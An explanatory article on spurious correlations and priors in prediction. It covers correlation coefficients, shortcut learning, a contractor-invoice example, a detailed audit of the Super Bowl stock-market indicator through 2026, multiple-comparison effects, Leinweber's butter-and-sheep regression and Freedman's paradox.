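# Spurious correlations and strong priors in prediction

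## What are spurious correlations and priors?

A spurious correlation is an association in data that a predictor can't rely on in new cases. A prior is what a person or computer program assumes about the possible patterns before seeing the data. The two are related because any large dataset contains accidental associations, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the rest. Whether a forecaster trusts one of these accidents depends partly on how much data there is and partly on the forecaster's prior. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning engineers all face this problem, but they don't all mean the same thing by "spurious".

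### Prediction from examples

The predictions discussed here usually start from a table. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses a table of house sales, in which each row, called an example, is one house. The columns hold its floor area, numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and walking time to the centre of town. The sale price, which the forecaster wants to predict, is the target, also called the label. A feature is any property of an example that a model can use to predict the target, such as the floor area, or the colour of the front door if it was recorded. An example can have very many features. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 120,000 numbers, each of which is a feature.

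A model is a rule that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn features into a prediction. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions come close to the known targets in the training data. We need predictions for houses that haven't sold yet, so the model has to be accurate out-of-sample, that is, on data that played no part in choosing or fitting it. The usual way to estimate this accuracy is to set some rows aside before training and score the finished model on them.

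How closely do a feature and a target move together? The standard measure is the correlation coefficient, written r. Take n examples, and let x_i be the feature's value and y_i the target's value in example number i, with x̄ and ȳ for the two averages. The definition in IUPAC's *correlation coefficient*, an entry in the international chemists' union's dictionary of terms, is then

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

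In the numerator, each example adds a positive amount when its feature and target are on the same side of their averages, and a negative amount when they are on opposite sides. The denominator rescales the total so that r always falls between −1 and 1. Suppose three houses measure 60, 80 and 100 square metres and sell for 200, 260 and 290 thousand dollars. The average area is 80 and the average price is 250. The numerator is (−20)(−50) + (0)(10) + (20)(40) = 1,800, the denominator is the square root of 800 × 4,200, or about 1,833, and r is about 0.98.

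The correlation coefficient r measures only how closely the points fit a straight line, and many real associations are not linear. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of café terraces in Montréal, where more people drink their coffee outside as the weather warms, until every table is taken and further warmth makes no difference. The paper therefore uses "correlation" broadly, for any observed relationship between two quantities, as do most writers on spurious correlation.

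The other caution, which matters more here, is that r is computed only from the n pairs of numbers and carries no information about why they are correlated. With only two houses, r is always exactly 1 or −1, unless they have the same area or price, in which case r is undefined. This is because a straight line passes through any two points. The correlation would be just as perfect if we replaced floor area with the number of letters in each seller's name, as long as the names differed in length.

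A model that relies on such patterns overfits, meaning that it fits accidents of the training data and is less accurate on new data as a result. *Dive into Deep Learning* compares it to a student who memorises the practice exams and does very well on them, but does poorly on the real exam. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another textbook, describes an overfitted model as one with high accuracy on its training set and low accuracy on the test set, usually because it has trained too long or has too many parameters and so has modelled the noise along with the signal.

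### Coincidences, third factors and shortcuts

People give the name "spurious correlation" to three different things.

One kind of spurious correlation is a coincidence in a finite sample. Say a commuter wears a red scarf on four days in November, and the bus is late on all four. In her records, the scarf perfectly predicts a late bus. But the two are unconnected, so if she keeps wearing the scarf until spring, the bus will be late on scarf days about as often as on other days. Bell and Wang give a similar example, in which the phase of the moon appears to go with air quality in one sample but not in a new one. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attribute such cases to sampling noise, the random variation in any sample drawn from a larger population.

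Another kind of spurious correlation arises when a third factor affects both quantities. Ice-cream sales and drownings rise and fall together over the year because hot weather leads people both to buy ice cream and to swim. Statisticians call the heat a confounder. They call the correlation spurious because neither quantity affects the other, so banning ice cream would not reduce drownings.

The association can still be useful for prediction. A lifeguard service with no thermometer, for example, could reasonably watch ice-cream sales. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but someone might still predict the tide fairly well from how bright the nights were. So the causal test is right for deciding what to change but too strict for someone who only wants to forecast.

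The remaining sense is the shortcut, a feature that really is associated with the answer in the training data, but not in all the situations where people use the model. In the standard example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a program that must tell cows from camels can score well by using the colour of the ground, but it can then misclassify a cow on a beach. The rule works as well as it does because cows usually do stand on grass, not because of an accident of the sample. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reserves the word "shortcut" for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions.

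An association produced by a third factor can also be a shortcut that fails when the situation changes. If an ice-cream chain sells its stock for almost nothing in January, sales soar while the beaches stay empty, and a drowning forecast based on sales will be far too high. For a forecaster, coincidences and shortcuts are spurious, but a confounded association is spurious only where the third factor can stop influencing one of the two quantities.

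Collecting more examples in the same way removes only the spurious correlations that are coincidences. As scarf days accumulate, the correlation between the scarf and the bus drifts towards zero. Ten more summers of ice-cream records will instead measure the association with drownings more exactly, because that association is real. Similarly, a million more photographs of cows in pastures only add evidence that grass predicts cows. Adding more features for the same examples makes coincidences more likely, since each new feature could match the outcome by accident. Geirhos and colleagues say that growing a dataset by some orders of magnitude does not remove the opportunities for shortcuts, because large and varied collections still contain systematic biases.

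*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the reason with a small artificial example. In the training environment, a hidden quantity raises both the target and a feature the model uses. In a second environment, the hidden quantity still raises the target but lowers the feature. The model continues to predict a high target when the feature is high, although a high feature now indicates a low target. A larger training sample makes the model's estimate of the training relation more precise, but that relation has the wrong sign in the second environment. A different kind of data would help, such as examples from the second environment or cows on beaches, as would knowledge that the relation can flip.

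A developer who mistakes a shortcut for a coincidence collects more of the same photographs and grows more confident in a bad rule. Testing the rule on photographs picked at random from the same collection doesn't reveal the error, because the cows in them stand on grass too. The shortcut therefore passes a test that most coincidences would fail. People who make the opposite error look for a mechanism when more data would have shown that the pattern was a coincidence.

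Sometimes a longer record isn't available. The Super Bowl indicator, which forecasts the year's share prices from the winner of American football's championship game, gains only one observation a year. Anyone who wants to judge such a pattern before there is enough data to test it has to use information from outside the record.

### Six invoices and two rules

*Dive into Deep Learning* gives an everyday example of prior assumptions. A contractor charges 350 dollars for three hours spent clearing a householder's drains and 250 dollars for two hours at a friend's house. Working out his prices from these bills requires two assumptions that the bills don't contain: that more hours cost more money, and that each bill is a fixed charge plus an hourly rate. Under those assumptions, the two bills are enough to show that he charges 50 dollars to turn up and 100 dollars an hour.

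Now add four more customers, and a column that nobody would normally keep.

| Customer | Hours worked | Letters in surname | Bill (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker | 3 | 6 | 350 |
| Jones | 2 | 5 | 250 |
| Robinson | 5 | 8 | 550 |
| Webb | 1 | 4 | 150 |
| Collins | 4 | 7 | 450 |
| Singh | 2 | 5 | 250 |

The rule "50 dollars plus 100 dollars an hour" fits all six bills to the dollar, and so does the rule "100 dollars for each letter of the surname, minus 250 dollars". Hours and surname length each have a correlation of exactly 1 with the bill. A seventh customer, Fernandez, has a two-hour job and nine letters in her surname. The hours rule predicts a bill of 250 dollars, and the surname rule predicts 650.

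The six bills support both rules equally, and no further analysis of them would separate the two. Nobody hesitates over which to choose, because we know from outside the bills that tradesmen charge for their time and do not count letters. This knowledge is a prior, more exactly a domain prior, because it comes from familiarity with the subject.

Where possible, statisticians write a prior as a probability distribution over the candidate rules. Here, the prior would put nearly all the probability on rules that use hours and very little on rules that use surnames.

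Fernandez's bill will very likely refute the surname rule, which fits the earlier bills only by coincidence, but other absurd rules will still fit. One is that the contractor charges his first seven customers 50 dollars plus 100 an hour, and everyone after them double. That rule fits the first six bills, and it will fit the seventh if Fernandez pays 250 dollars. An eighth customer's bill can refute it, but not a version in which the doubling starts with the ninth customer. As Bell and Wang put it, infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly. More data will rule out any particular absurd rule, but others will always fit the data collected so far, and only an assumption excludes them.

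A computer program also has to determine how much weight to give hours and letters, whether or not anyone has thought about it. Without the column headings, they are just two lists of numbers that predict the bills equally well. One common kind of method chooses the fit with the smallest weights among equally good fits. Here it would weight the two lists equally, charging 50 dollars per hour plus 50 dollars per letter, minus 100 dollars. This formula matches all six bills but predicts 450 dollars for Fernandez, a price no person would propose.

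The preference for small weights is part of the method's inductive bias, which is everything in a learning method that leads it to learn one pattern rather than another that fits the data equally well. A prior in the strict sense is an assumption that someone could write down and defend. Inductive bias also includes preferences that come from the model's form or training, even ones its builders never intended.

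Sources disagree, at least in emphasis, about how far data can replace assumptions. *Dive into Deep Learning* holds that with more data one can train more powerful models and rely less on preconceived assumptions. Geirhos and colleagues maintain that data cannot replace assumptions. Both seem right, but about different kinds of assumption. With a thousand varied invoices, one would not need to assume a fixed charge plus an hourly rate, because the invoices would show how prices are set. One would still need to assume that the next customer will be charged from the same price list.

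Priors also differ in strength. Suppose Fernandez's bill is for 650 dollars. Someone with a weak prior in favour of hourly charging might adopt the surname rule immediately. Someone with a strong prior, which only a large amount of evidence can overturn, would first suspect a typing error or a weekend surcharge. If the next twenty bills also matched the surname rule regardless of hours, even that person should accept it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a prior in the light of evidence, determines how quickly they should change their mind.

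A strong prior helps only if it is accurate. If the contractor had really been charging by the distance he drove, a strong belief that he charged by the hour would have delayed the discovery. Inductive biases can mislead in the same way. Ye and colleagues point out that when several hypotheses fit limited data equally well, a learning method tends to settle on one of the simplest, which may be the spurious one. For example, a patch of green is much simpler to detect than the shape of a cow.

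## How well has the Super Bowl predicted the stock market?

From 1967 to 2025, the Super Bowl indicator correctly predicted the direction of the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large US companies, in 39 of 59 years. Someone who forecast a rise every year would have been right in 44. But for its first two decades the indicator did better than a constant forecast of a rise, and well enough that the *Journal of Finance* published a paper on it.

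The Super Bowl indicator predicts that share prices will rise over the year if the winner comes from the old National Football League (NFL) and fall if it comes from the old American Football League (AFL). The AFL was the younger of the two rival leagues, and from January 1967 their champions met in a game later called the Super Bowl. The leagues merged before the 1970 season into a single NFL with two conferences, the National Football Conference (NFC) and the American Football Conference (AFC), whose champions now play each other in the Super Bowl. All ten AFL teams joined the AFC, along with three old NFL teams, the Pittsburgh Steelers, Baltimore Colts and Cleveland Browns, to even up the numbers.

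### A sportswriter's joke

The sportswriter Leonard Koppett published the rule in the *Sporting News* in February 1978. *Super Bowl Indicator and Equity Markets* (Schmidt and Clayton, 2017) reports that he observed it had held for all 11 Super Bowls through 1977, and that his point was that a numerical association may have no causal meaning. In *Super Bowl Indicator*, a 2011 column for the *Wall Street Journal*, Zweig wrote that he could not find the *New York Times* article in which people often say the rule first appeared, and that Koppett couldn't cite one when Zweig interviewed him in December 2001.

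Koppett told Zweig that he had meant it all as satire. Decades earlier, he and two friends, a baseball-club owner and a finance professor, had jokingly theorized that batting averages and share prices should move in opposite directions. He later noticed the football pattern and put both into his columns. The second of these columns, Sports Illustrated's *If the Bulls and the Bears Have You Buffaloed* (1979), reports that the batting rule had held in 12 of the previous 14 years and the football rule in 12 out of 12.

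The column also explains the batting rule. A batter has to overcome the instinct to dodge a fast ball, and he supposedly does this better when his investments are falling and he feels less smug. The batting rule held in only 2 of the 11 years from 1931 to 1941, which Koppett excused by saying that the theory needs players with money in shares, and those were the years of the Depression and the war. He offered no explanation for the football rule, which had the better record. When Zweig spoke to him, Koppett was still astonished that anyone had believed it, calling it "too stupid to believe."

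### The first 22 years

People kept repeating the rule because it kept working. Krueger and Kennedy (1990), in *An Examination of the Super Bowl Stock Market Predictor*, tested it on the games from 1967 to 1988 using five market indexes and found it right in 20 of 22 years (91%). They concluded that an investor who reacted to the results would clearly have outperformed the market. They also warned that the accuracy might not last, since no obvious theory connected the game to share prices.

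Jeffery Born and Yousra Acherqui later recalculated the profits in a working paper, which the investment firm Alpha Architect summarised in *A Re-Examination of the Super Bowl Stock Market Predictor* (2013). Their investor buys the S&P 500 when an old-NFL team wins and sells it short, a bet that pays off if prices fall, when an old-AFL team wins. Over Krueger and Kennedy's 22 years, this would have returned 13.72% a year, against 5.80% for holding the index, both excluding dividends. But part of the 13.72% comes from price changes between 1 January and the game, before anyone knew who would win. Starting the day after the game reduces the return to 11.28%, still nearly twice the return from holding the index.

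In 1989, Edward Dyl, a finance professor at the University of Arizona, looked at the market's performance in the four weeks after each Super Bowl since Koppett's first column. Zweig reports that Dyl found an average gain of 2.9% when an old-NFL team won and an average loss of 4.6% when an old-AFL team won. Dyl pointed out that the game could move the market even if investors did not believe the rule, as long as they thought other people might. A trader who expects others to buy after an old-NFL win can profit by buying first, and enough such traders would push prices up.

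This explanation is clever, but there is little evidence for it. Between Koppett's first column and Dyl's study, old-AFL teams won only two Super Bowls, in 1981 and 1984, so the 4.6% loss is an average of two cases. When Dyl updated his figures to include games up to 2010, the gain after old-NFL wins shrank to about 1.1% and the loss after old-AFL wins to about 0.1%.

Schmidt and Clayton checked the day after the game, when any rush to buy or sell should be easiest to see. The S&P 500 moved in the predicted direction on 27 of 50 of those days, and on only 12 of the 26 since Krueger and Kennedy's paper made the rule better known. Dyl's explanation also can't account for the rule's record in the 11 years before anyone had heard of it.

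### Compared with forecasting a rise every year

Schmidt and Clayton list the market's return for every year from 1967 to 2016. The S&P 500 rose in 29 of the 34 years when an old-NFL team or a newer NFC team won, and in 8 of the 16 years when an old-AFL team or a newer AFC team won. The rule was therefore right about 29 rises and 8 falls, or 37 of the 50 years (74%).

The stock market rises in most years, so the football rule's score of 74% should be compared with the market's base rate, meaning how often it rises, rather than with a coin toss. The base rate was also 37 in 50, so forecasting a rise every year would have been right exactly as often as the football rule. The two methods give the same forecast whenever an old-NFL or NFC team wins. In the other 16 years their forecasts differed, and each was right 8 times.

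How often would a rule with no connection to the market have been right? The winner pointed to a rise in 68% of years and the market rose in 74%. If the two were independent, they would agree with probability

$$0.68 \times 0.74 + 0.32 \times 0.26 \approx 0.59$$

The first product is the chance that the winner points to a rise and the market rises, and the second is the chance that the winner points to a fall and the market falls. By chance alone, the rule would therefore be right in about 29 of 50 years, and it was right in 37. If we kept the 37 rises and 13 falls in place and assigned the 16 old-AFL and AFC wins to the 50 years at random, the rule would be right in 37 or more years about 1.2% of the time. This figure makes the rule look better than it should, because it includes the years that suggested the rule to Koppett and doesn't account for how many other rules someone could have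 tried.

The 50-year record does contain an association, even though the rule did no better than "always up". The market rose in 50% of the years when an old-AFL or AFC team won, compared with 85% of the other years. A forecaster who believed both numbers would still gain no accuracy, because at 50% either forecast is equally likely to be right.

The association also comes almost entirely from the early years. The table below splits the record at the end of Krueger and Kennedy's data and adds the nine years since Schmidt and Clayton's table ends.

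| Years | Market rose after an old-NFL or NFC win | Market rose after an old-AFL or AFC win | Rule right | "Always up" right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1988 | 15 of 15 | 2 of 7 | 20 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| 1989–2016 | 14 of 19 | 6 of 9 | 17 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| 2017–2025 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| 1967–2025 | 31 of 38 | 13 of 21 | 39 of 59 | 44 of 59 |

Through 1988, the rule was right in three more years out of 22 than "always up". Since then it has been right in 19 of 37 years, against 27 for "always up". In those years the market rose more often after the supposedly bad result (11 of 14 years) than after the supposedly good one (16 of 23). If we repeat the random scattering with all 59 years, the rule does at least as well as it did in reality about 9% of the time, up from 1.2% for the first 50 years. We'd expect this increase as the record grows if the rule was a coincidence.

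Born and Acherqui found that an investor who traded on the Super Bowl result from 1989 to 2012 would have earned 3.95% a year, while one who held the S&P 500 throughout would have earned 7.06%.

### What counts as a win, and what counts as a rise

The rule's score depends on several choices that its one-sentence version leaves open, including which stock index to use. Over the same 50 years, the rule was right 37 times on the S&P 500, 38 times on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) index, and 40 times on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which follows 30 large companies. "Always up" was right 37, 36 and 36 times, respectively. A defender of the rule in 2016 could therefore have picked the Dow and claimed a lead of four years. By the end of 2025, "always up" was ahead on the Dow, with 43 correct years to the rule's 42.

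These differences come from a few years in which the market barely moved or the indexes disagreed. In 1970, after the Kansas City Chiefs of the AFL won, the S&P 500 rose by 0.1% and the Dow by 4.8%, but the NYSE index fell by 2.5%, so the prediction was right only on the NYSE index. Koppett's perfect record for the first 11 games therefore holds only on that index. The same is true of the 12 out of 12 in his second column, because the Dow fell in 1978 after the Dallas Cowboys won.

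Schmidt and Clayton also tried counting a year as correct if any of the three indexes moved the right way. This raises the score to 43 of 50, though they admit that it makes the coincidence look more extreme. In their text, they count 14 years in which the indexes did not all move in the same direction, but their table of returns shows only 8.

Sorting the teams by their present conference instead of their old league makes a much bigger difference. Fortune (2016) gives the simpler rule that many newspapers use, in which an NFC win predicts a rise and an AFC win predicts a fall. This reverses the forecast for the Steelers and the Colts, who came from the old NFL but have played in the AFC since the merger. The Steelers won in 1975, 1976, 1979, 1980, 2006 and 2009, and the Colts in 1971 and 2007. The S&P 500 rose in all eight of those years, so sorting by conference turns eight hits into misses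 and cuts the score from 37 to 29 out of 50.

As early as January 1989, the Los Angeles Times column *Reality Wears Loser's Jersey in Super Bowl Stock Theory* argued that the theory works only if one counts the Steelers as an NFC team. It attributed the theory's accuracy of better than 90% to the fact that, in recent years, stocks had almost always risen and AFC teams had almost always lost.

The complaint about the Steelers is only partly fair. Koppett sorted teams by their old league from the beginning, so nobody reclassified the Steelers later to rescue the rule. But he chose that wording after seeing the first 11 results. If he had sorted by conference, the rule would have missed three of the 11 even on the NYSE index, and he would not have had the perfect record he joked about.

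Koppett's wording also doesn't cover teams founded after the merger. Schmidt and Clayton assign each one to the conference it belonged to when it won, so wins by the Tampa Bay Buccaneers (2003) and Seattle Seahawks (2014) count as predictions of a rise, and those by the Baltimore Ravens (2001 and 2013) as predictions of a fall. All three teams' assignments are open to argument. Tampa Bay spent its first season in the AFC, and Adams (2026), in *A Super Bowl 60 Portfolio Pick*, notes that purists still dispute how to count its 2003 win. The Ravens were the Cleveland Browns, an old NFL team, until they moved to Baltimore in 1996, although the NFL treats them as a new team.

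These arguments make very little difference. Counting the Ravens as old NFL makes 2001 a miss and 2013 a hit, so the total stays at 37. Leaving out all four wins by newer teams gives 34 of 46, again 74%.

### Why published figures disagree

Most of the success rates in the press are based on the Dow and were calculated at different dates. In early 1999, The Christian Science Monitor's *Bowl games* gave 87.5%, or 28 of 32 years. A count from January 2022 gave 41 of 55, or 75%. A year later the rule had missed again, and AARP's *The Super Bowl Stock Indicator* gave 73%, which matches 41 of 56. Through 2025, the count is 42 of 59, or 71%, for the Dow, and the success rate for the S&P 500 is 66%.

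AARP also reports that the Dow rose in 82% of the years when an NFC team won. This matches 32 of 39 wins, but only if the Steelers, Colts and Ravens, which are AFC teams, are counted as NFC teams. AARP describes a simplified version of the rule but gives the score for the original version. Adams, writing just before the 2026 game, gives both "nearly 80%" and roughly three-quarters of 59 games. Both figures are higher than the count on either the Dow or the S&P 500.

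Counting dividends also changes the score. InvestmentNews' *What a Super Bowl win means for your stocks* quotes an analyst at the company that runs the S&P 500, who found that the rule was right in 37 of the 47 years up to 2013, or 78.7%. He used total returns, which add dividends to price changes, and this turned the small losses of 1994 and 2011 into gains. The same change helps "always up", which also scores 37 of 47.

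Aaron Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, makes the most serious defence of the rule in *The Super Bowl, Markets and Myths. What Can You Believe?* (Bloomberg View, 2018). He argues that the rule is a poor example of data mining, the practice of searching many candidate predictors and keeping those that fit the past. A mined pattern should fail when people test it on new years, but he says this one kept working after Koppett announced it, succeeding in 34 of the following 40 years. Allowing for how often the market rises and old-NFL teams win, he estimates the odds of this happening by chance at about 1 in 8,000.

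Brown is right that results after 1978 are better evidence than the ones Koppett started from. But 34 successes is the top of his own range, which runs from 29 to 34 depending on the index, how one sorts the newer teams, and whether one measures over the calendar year or from one Super Bowl to the next. Calculating the odds for the best of these versions makes the result look rarer than it is, unless one allows for the choice. On calendar years, with the newer teams sorted as Schmidt and Clayton sort them, the rule was right in 27 of the 40 years from 1978 to 2017 on the S&P 500 and in 30 on the Dow. Predicting a rise every year would have been right 31 times on the S&P 500. From 2018 to 2025, the rule was right in two of eight years.

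### The 2026 game

On 8 February 2026 the Seattle Seahawks beat the New England Patriots 29–13 (MPR News, 2026). The next day, *The Super Bowl Rule* (Mould, 2026) presented the result as good news for shares because Seattle plays in the NFC. Schmidt and Clayton's method also forecasts a rise for 2026. Koppett's own wording gives no forecast, because Seattle entered the league in 1976, six years after the merger. Seattle played one season in the NFC, moved to the AFC, and returned to the NFC in 2002.

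Mould himself says the effect has become less pronounced. Before the game, Barchart published figures from Ryan Detrick, a market strategist at Carson Group. According to these figures, the S&P 500 had gained an average of 10.2% in years when an NFC team won and 8.1% when an AFC team won. Detrick groups teams by their current conference and ignores the old leagues. Stocks had risen in 12 of the last 13 years with an AFC winner and fell 0.7% in the other, 2015.

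On 3 December 2026 the S&P 500 stood at 7,405.98, up 8.2% since the start of the year, and the Dow was up 6.4%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 12/3/2026* (2026). The S&P 500 would have to fall about 7.6% in the last four weeks of December to end the year down. If it doesn't, the rule will have been right in 40 of 60 years and "always up" in 45. Both forecast a rise for 2026, so the year's result cannot change the gap between them. They would have disagreed if New England, an old AFL team, had won the Super Bowl.

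## How does chance produce absurd correlations?

Chance produces absurd correlations in two main ways. One is search. If people compare an outcome with enough unrelated features, some feature will match it closely. The other is drift. Two quantities that wander or trend over the years often move together for long stretches, even when they are unrelated. The Super Bowl rule came from search. Both search and drift contributed to the famous correlation between American share prices and butter production in Bangladesh.

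### How many tries does a perfect rule take?

In the first 11 Super Bowl seasons, old-NFL teams won six times and the New York Stock Exchange index rose in six years, and they were the same six years. Suppose the game and the market had nothing to do with each other. The number of ways to pick six years out of 11 is

$$\binom{11}{6} = \frac{11!}{6!\,5!} = 462$$

and only one of them picks out the six rising years. An unrelated rule that forecasts six rises and five falls therefore has a 1 in 462 chance of a perfect record.

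Koppett noticed his rule after the 11 results were in, and a sportswriter has hundreds of other results to compare with share prices. If 462 such rules each have a 1 in 462 chance of fitting perfectly, on average one of them will. The fit would be fairly strong evidence if he had chosen the rule before the 1967 game and considered no others.

More generally, let α be the chance that a single unrelated rule passes some test, and let m be the number of rules someone tries. If the tries are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − α) multiplied by itself m times, so

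$$P(\text{at least one passes}) = 1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

With α = 1/462, this probability is 48% after 300 tries and 89% after 1,000. A rule doesn't need to forecast the right number of rises to succeed by chance. If you toss a coin for each of the 11 years, there is a 1 in 2,048 chance that the heads will match the rising years, or 1 in 1,024 if you may decide afterwards whether heads means a rise or a fall. With that choice, if you toss 1,000 coins 11 times each, there is a 62% chance that at least one will match all 11 years.

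Most researchers use a much easier test than a perfect record. They call a correlation significant at the 5% level if unrelated data would produce one at least that strong no more than 5% of the time. At that level, testing 14 unrelated features gives a better-than-even chance that at least one will be significant, and testing 100 makes it nearly certain.

Leinweber (1995), in *Stupid Data Miner Tricks*, writes that if you look at 100 regressions that are significant at this level, five of them are there by chance. This is a common mistake. Five in 100 *unrelated* features pass the test, but the share of passing features that are unrelated could be anything, depending on how many candidates had a real relation. If none did, every feature that passed is a coincidence.

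For the Super Bowl rule, m should be the number of rules that someone would have published if they had worked, and nobody knows that number. It could be large even if Koppett didn't test hundreds of rules himself, because many people follow both sport and share prices, and those who notice no pattern don't write columns about it.

Choices of definition add tries that nobody writes down. For the football rule, three choices of index and two each of team sorting, starting date and dividend treatment give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions. Someone who has looked at 20 sporting events, each in 24 versions, has made 480 comparisons but may honestly remember making 20. Because the versions overlap heavily, they amount to fewer than 480 independent tries, but more than 20.

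### The strongest correlation in a table of noise

The same reasoning applies to correlation coefficients. In n independent observations of two unrelated quantities, the correlation r varies around zero from sample to sample, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 1/√n. For 50 observations that is 0.14, so a single unrelated feature will rarely have a correlation stronger than 0.3.

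Now compare the target with m unrelated features and keep the best. The probability that any one of them exceeds a given r, in either direction, falls off roughly as e^(−nr²/2), so the expected number that exceed it is about m times this. The strongest correlation should lie near the point where the expected number is one:

$$m\,e^{-nr^2/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

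For 1,000 features and 50 observations, the formula gives a typical maximum correlation of 0.53. This is slightly too high because the derivation drops a factor from the probability, and an exact calculation gives about 0.46. The best of 1,000 columns of random numbers will therefore have a correlation of about 0.5 with the target, which many people would consider worth publishing.

The formula breaks down when there are very few observations. For 1,000 features and ten observations it gives 1.18, but a correlation can't exceed 1. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes that with a fixed number of observations, the largest chance correlation can get close to 1 as features are added.

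Adding rows weakens the strongest chance correlation much more than adding columns strengthens it. Going from 1,000 features to a million raises the formula's result by only 41%, because m enters through its logarithm, while quadrupling the number of observations halves it. The strongest chance correlation is about 0.12 with 1,000 features and 1,000 rows, and about 0.005 with a million of each. A growing dataset can therefore contain more coincidences while each of them gets weaker.

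Tyler Vigen did a search of this sort over public statistics and published the absurd charts on a website and in a book. Patakosmos' *Spurious Correlations* explains that Vigen doesn't mean the charts to imply causation or to make people distrust research. One chart, reprinted in Calude and Longo's *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016), shows a correlation of r = 0.952 between the marriage rate in Kentucky and the number of people who drowned after falling out of a fishing boat.

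A search like this can compare every series with every other, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of series. A thousand series make 499,500 pairs. If each series consisted of 12 independent yearly values, about one unrelated pair in 560,000 would have a correlation as strong as Vigen's, so a thousand series would contain about one such pair. Real series drift over time, so they produce such correlations far more often.

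### Butter, cheese and sheep

David Leinweber, who worked in quantitative investing, got tired of colleagues who mined data for stock-market predictors. According to Zweig's *Data Mining Isn't a Good Bet For Stock-Market Predictions*, he looked for one so silly that no sensible person could believe it. He searched a United Nations CD-ROM of data series from 140 countries and chose butter production in Bangladesh.

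Butter alone gave an R² of 0.75 with the S&P 500. R² is the share of the variation in the target that a fitted model accounts for. With one feature, it is the square of the correlation r, so r was about 0.87. Leinweber's text describes the period as ten years, but the charts show 13, the number Zweig gives. With ten independent yearly values, about one unrelated series in 840 would fit this well, and a CD-ROM with six series per country would contain 840 series.

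He then added American butter and cheese production, which raised R² to 0.95, and the sheep populations of both countries, which raised it to 0.99. These additions required much less luck than the original butter series. Any unrelated feature raises R² by 1/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of observations, so nine unrelated features can fit ten values exactly. Leinweber says of the last step, "Pretty much anything would have worked, but we like sheep." The model was useless for any year outside the period he had fitted.

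Leinweber also built a model without farm products, using only the calendar year to predict the S&P 500. A straight line fits any two points, a parabola fits any three, and a polynomial of degree n − 1 fits any n. His polynomial of degree nine therefore matched all ten of the index's closing values from 1983 to 1992, but it predicted a value of minus 64,311 for the end of 1993. When he added the true 1993 value and raised the degree to ten, the polynomial again fit perfectly and predicted plus 82,931 for 1994.

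Leinweber points out that a model with interest rates, economic growth and housing starts could have statistics as good as those in these absurd examples and be just as meaningless.

### Freedman's experiment with pure noise

Search can also happen inside a single analysis, when someone fits a model, drops the features that don't seem to matter, and fits it again. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman tried this on random numbers in *A Note on Screening Regression Equations*. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2010) reports that his table had 100 rows and 51 columns. He treated one column as the target and used the other 50 as features in a regression, which predicts the target from a weighted sum of the features.

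The fit had an R² of 0.50, as the 1/(n − 1) rule predicts for 50 unrelated features and 100 rows. The standard test of the whole model was correctly non-significant, since random data would fit at least as well 53% of the time. One feature was significant at the 5% level. Fifteen were significant at the much looser 25% level, where we would expect about 12 or 13 by chance alone.

Freedman then kept those 15, dropped the other 35, and ran the regression again on the same 100 rows. R² fell to 0.36, but the test of the whole model now gave a probability of 1 in 2,000 of such a good fit by chance. Six of the 15 features were significant at the 5% level. The only change was the removal of the columns that looked least related to the target.

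The test went wrong because it assumes that the 15 features were chosen without looking at the target. Under that assumption, 1 in 2,000 is correct. But the 35 rejected columns no longer appear in the calculation, so it can't allow for them. *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) describes the error as a form of data reuse, in which the output of one procedure is used in another on the same data.

The paradox matters in practice because an analyst may see dropping weak features and refitting as routine cleanup and not think to report it. A reader who sees only the second regression then has no way to detect the problem.

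Freedman's screening step was also a small search by modern standards. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* describes fitting every possible combination of features, which for 20 features is 1,048,576 models for each table of random numbers. Doing the same for 50 features required too much computation, because there are about 10¹⁵ combinations.

### Are coincidences unavoidable?

Calude and Longo, a computer scientist and a mathematician, argue that large databases necessarily contain meaningless patterns. They were responding to Chris Anderson's claim, in a 2008 *Wired* essay, that with enough data, correlation makes theories unnecessary.

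The argument uses Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics about how large something has to be before it is certain to contain a pattern. For example, the string 01100110 has no three identical digits at equal distances. If we add a 0 to the end, there are zeros in positions 1, 5 and 9, and if we add a 1, there are ones in positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 nine-digit strings of zeros and ones contain such a pattern. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to patterns of any length and to any number of different digits, as long as the string is long enough. Ramsey's theorem is a similar result about relations. In any group of six people, for example, there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers.

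These theorems cover every string, including one made by tossing coins, so a data miner who would accept any pattern is certain to find one in a big enough database. Calude and Longo do therefore prove that finding *some* regularity in such a database is no evidence of a law behind it.

But the theorems explain very little about the coincidences people run into. A string of zeros and ones needs 1,132 digits to guarantee six equally spaced identical digits, but a random string of about 20 digits already contains one such pattern on average. Ordinary probability therefore explains most coincidences, which appear in far less data than Ramsey theory needs to guarantee them.

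No theorem guarantees a strong correlation between two columns, which is also different from the patterns in these theorems. Calude and Longo write that more data means more arbitrary correlations. This is true of the number of patterns, but adding independent rows shrinks the largest accidental r.

Their other main claim is that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious, but they define a spurious correlation narrowly, as one that appears in a randomly generated database. They then show that almost all long strings are random, meaning that no computer program can compress them by much. For instance, fewer than 1 in 10⁸² strings of 2,048 binary digits can be shortened by 13.6%.

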